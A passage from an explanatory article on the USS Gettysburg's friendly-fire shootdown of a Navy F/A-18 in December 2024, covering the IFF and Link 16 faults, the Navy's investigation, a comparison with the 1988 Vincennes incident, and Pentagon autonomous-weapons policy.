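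After the Carney's engagement, the Navy set up a round-the-clock watch to advise ships in the region. Eckstein (2024), in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*, reports that crews sent in an account of each engagement along with data from their sensors and combat systems. Analysts replied with advice on tactics and settings, while engineers at the Navy and Lockheed Martin looked for faults they could fix in software. The engineers could send small changes to ships without waiting for the next major version of Aegis, and some ships soon had updates for fighting drones. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who led the effort, said the changes had significantly increased capability but would not describe them, so they are not evidence that crews gave the computer more authority to fire.

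Business Insider reported that in February 2024 a German warship mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, but a technical malfunction kept the ship's missiles from reaching it.

### The Gettysburg fires on its own aircraft

The Gettysburg ran air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had operated with the group's other ships on only seven of the previous 45 days. It rejoined them in the Red Sea on 18 December 2024.

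Three days later the Truman's aircraft carried out their first strikes on Yemen. The Gettysburg's crew had no part in the planning, and the air wing did not send its air-defence briefing to every unit involved. Marine Corps Times (2025) reconstructed the evening from the Navy's investigation. The aircraft took off at about 17:00 GMT. From about 18:00 until just after 21:00, the Gettysburg lost Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities. The Houthis struck back sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

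The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, and there were reports of more drones in the air, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. As the jets began coming back to land, the watch in the Gettysburg's combat information center changed over, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators did not know about a fault in the ship's IFF. The cruiser was also recovering a helicopter, which reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shooting. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar plane that was supposed to watch the same airspace, had radar trouble.

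People on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed. But two F/A-18F Super Hornets were still in the air, labelled "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

At 23:25 GMT, in the early hours of 22 December local time, the ship launched a Standard missile at the first jet, a tanker approaching the carrier. The two men aboard watched the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone. When it turned toward them they ejected, and rescuers later pulled them from the sea. The second jet, which had just taken fuel from the first, was about a minute behind. Its pilot lit the afterburners, and another missile from the Gettysburg passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The ship's crew also targeted a third Navy aircraft but did not fire.

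On the carrier, the admiral's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols where the supposed missile had been. Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group operated under command by negation, so it was up to the admiral, or the battle watch captain standing in for him, to stop Hodges. The battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have prevented the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. He had little time to do so, because the two launches came within about a minute. Most of the five minutes passed after both missiles had gone, but an order then would still have protected the third aircraft.

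### Replies that did not reach the screen

The investigators listed several intermittent IFF faults aboard the Gettysburg. Old replies stayed on the display, and replies in Mode V, the encrypted military mode, sometimes failed to appear. Other replies did not match tracks from a second network that ships use to share radar data. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks. The crew had not properly reported these problems up the chain of command. A Navy official later said that the IFF fault was not confined to cruisers.

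Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, explained the incident in more detail in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, ten months before the Navy released its findings. He wrote that Aegis automatically sends a Mode V interrogation before any missile shot and blocks the launch if the target answers correctly. According to Eyer, the Gettysburg's Command and Decision software had arrived with faults that the Navy's engineers had not disclosed to the ship, and it sometimes delayed Mode V replies, Link 16 position reports and messages from the operators who identify radar signals.

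This kind of safeguard protects a friendly aircraft only if the system receives the aircraft's reply. Otherwise, the system treats the aircraft as it would a missile.

Eyer also wrote that one operator received a correct Mode V reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, and that another recognised the jet by its radar signal. By his account, the second man reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. The official findings support Eyer on the IFF faults, the Link 16 position reports and the reduced radar coverage, but his account of the two operators depends on informants he did not name. If it is right, people on the Gettysburg knew what the aircraft was but the captain did not find out in time, much as the correct altitude did not reach Rogers.

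### Compared with the Vincennes

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Iranian airliner | Two US Navy jets returning to their carrier |
| What the crew thought it was | F-14 fighter | Anti-ship cruise missiles |
| IFF | A military reply, probably from another aircraft | Faults that kept genuine replies off the display |
| Ship's own data | Correct altitude and civil code | Jets tracked but labelled "unknown" |
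| Fighting just before | Gun battle with boats | Missile and drone attack |
| Weakness in the watch | Air-defence coordinator not fully qualified | New operators unaware of the IFF fault |
| Warnings from others | "Possible COMAIR", which Rogers acknowledged | Calls to cease fire that the crew ignored or did not hear |
| Superior officer | Agreed to the engagement, but wanted a warning first | Gave no order for almost five minutes |
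| Finding on the captain | Acted prudently | "Neither reasonable nor prudent" |

Crowe had listed the shortage of time among the reasons for clearing Rogers. The Gettysburg's investigators rejected that excuse, finding that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The ship's crew may still have felt they had too little time. Fortune (2024) noted that Houthi fire had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide, and anyone who mistakes a contact for a cruise missile will think he has to act at once, so the time pressure was partly a result of the mistake.

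The investigators also blamed "expectation and false belief". This differed from the scenario fulfillment of 1988, in which the TIC apparently took no notice of figures that contradicted him. The Gettysburg's operators expected their IFF and Link 16 to be working, so they had reason to treat the absence of a friendly reply as evidence of a threat. Suppose a working IFF misses one friendly aircraft in 100. A missing reply is then 100 times as probable from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a fault hides half of all friendly replies, a missing reply is only twice as probable from a missile, which makes it weak evidence. If the operators had known about the fault, they could have given the missing reply less weight.

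The verdicts on the two captains are hard to reconcile. The Navy cleared Rogers, whose ship had accurate data, but Hodges took most of the blame despite his faulty equipment. Fogarty judged Rogers on the information he had and used. The later investigators applied a different standard, measuring Hodges's decision against "the totality of information available" to him, and held that he could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in his equipment and crew. By that standard Rogers would have had a much weaker defence, because the altitude was on a read-out he seldom looked at.

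Their reference to Hodges's "decision to engage" also suggests that a person ordered these launches and that the computer did not fire on its own under Auto-Special.

### Who took the blame

The Navy released the investigation on 4 December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little training together, too little cohesion in the strike group and, on the cruiser, a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up until a mistaken colleague listens. The summary does not mention the IFF or Link 16 faults, but Navy officials told reporters the same day that they had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the shootdown and had begun 15 training initiatives.

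Although the equipment was bad, the investigators still faulted people at every level for missing warning signs or keeping quiet, and for relying too much on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, also faulted himself, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group from its equipment problems and lack of proficiency.

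Outsiders can check less of this account than they could in 1988, because the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions, along with the names of those responsible and any punishments. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* reported that a senior official would say only that the measures ranged from making people requalify for their watch stations to procedures under military law. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Marine Corps Times reported that the Navy relieved him of his post, while The Washington Times reported that he had finished a standard two-year tour and that the public version does not show whether the Navy fired him. The cruiser returned to Norfolk in March 2026 from another five-month deployment, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Gettysburg Returns to Naval Station Norfolk from U.S. Southern Command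 Missions* (2026).

### What Pentagon policy allows

American policy allows a ship to defend itself automatically, as Auto-Special does. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against time-critical or saturation attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. A mode in which a person chooses each target does not need this approval either.

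The exemption depends on the kind of attack a weapon is meant to stop, not on how well the crew can tell an attacker from anything else. The Gettysburg's group had been under missile attack that night, but a computer with authority to fire at unidentified fast contacts would have had the same gaps in its IFF data as the crew did.

Other parts of the directive address that problem more directly. They require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the controls show trained operators the system's status clearly. The directive sets no minimum time for that judgment. The Gettysburg's new watch lacked a clear picture of the system's status because they had no indication that the missing replies came from a fault in their own ship.
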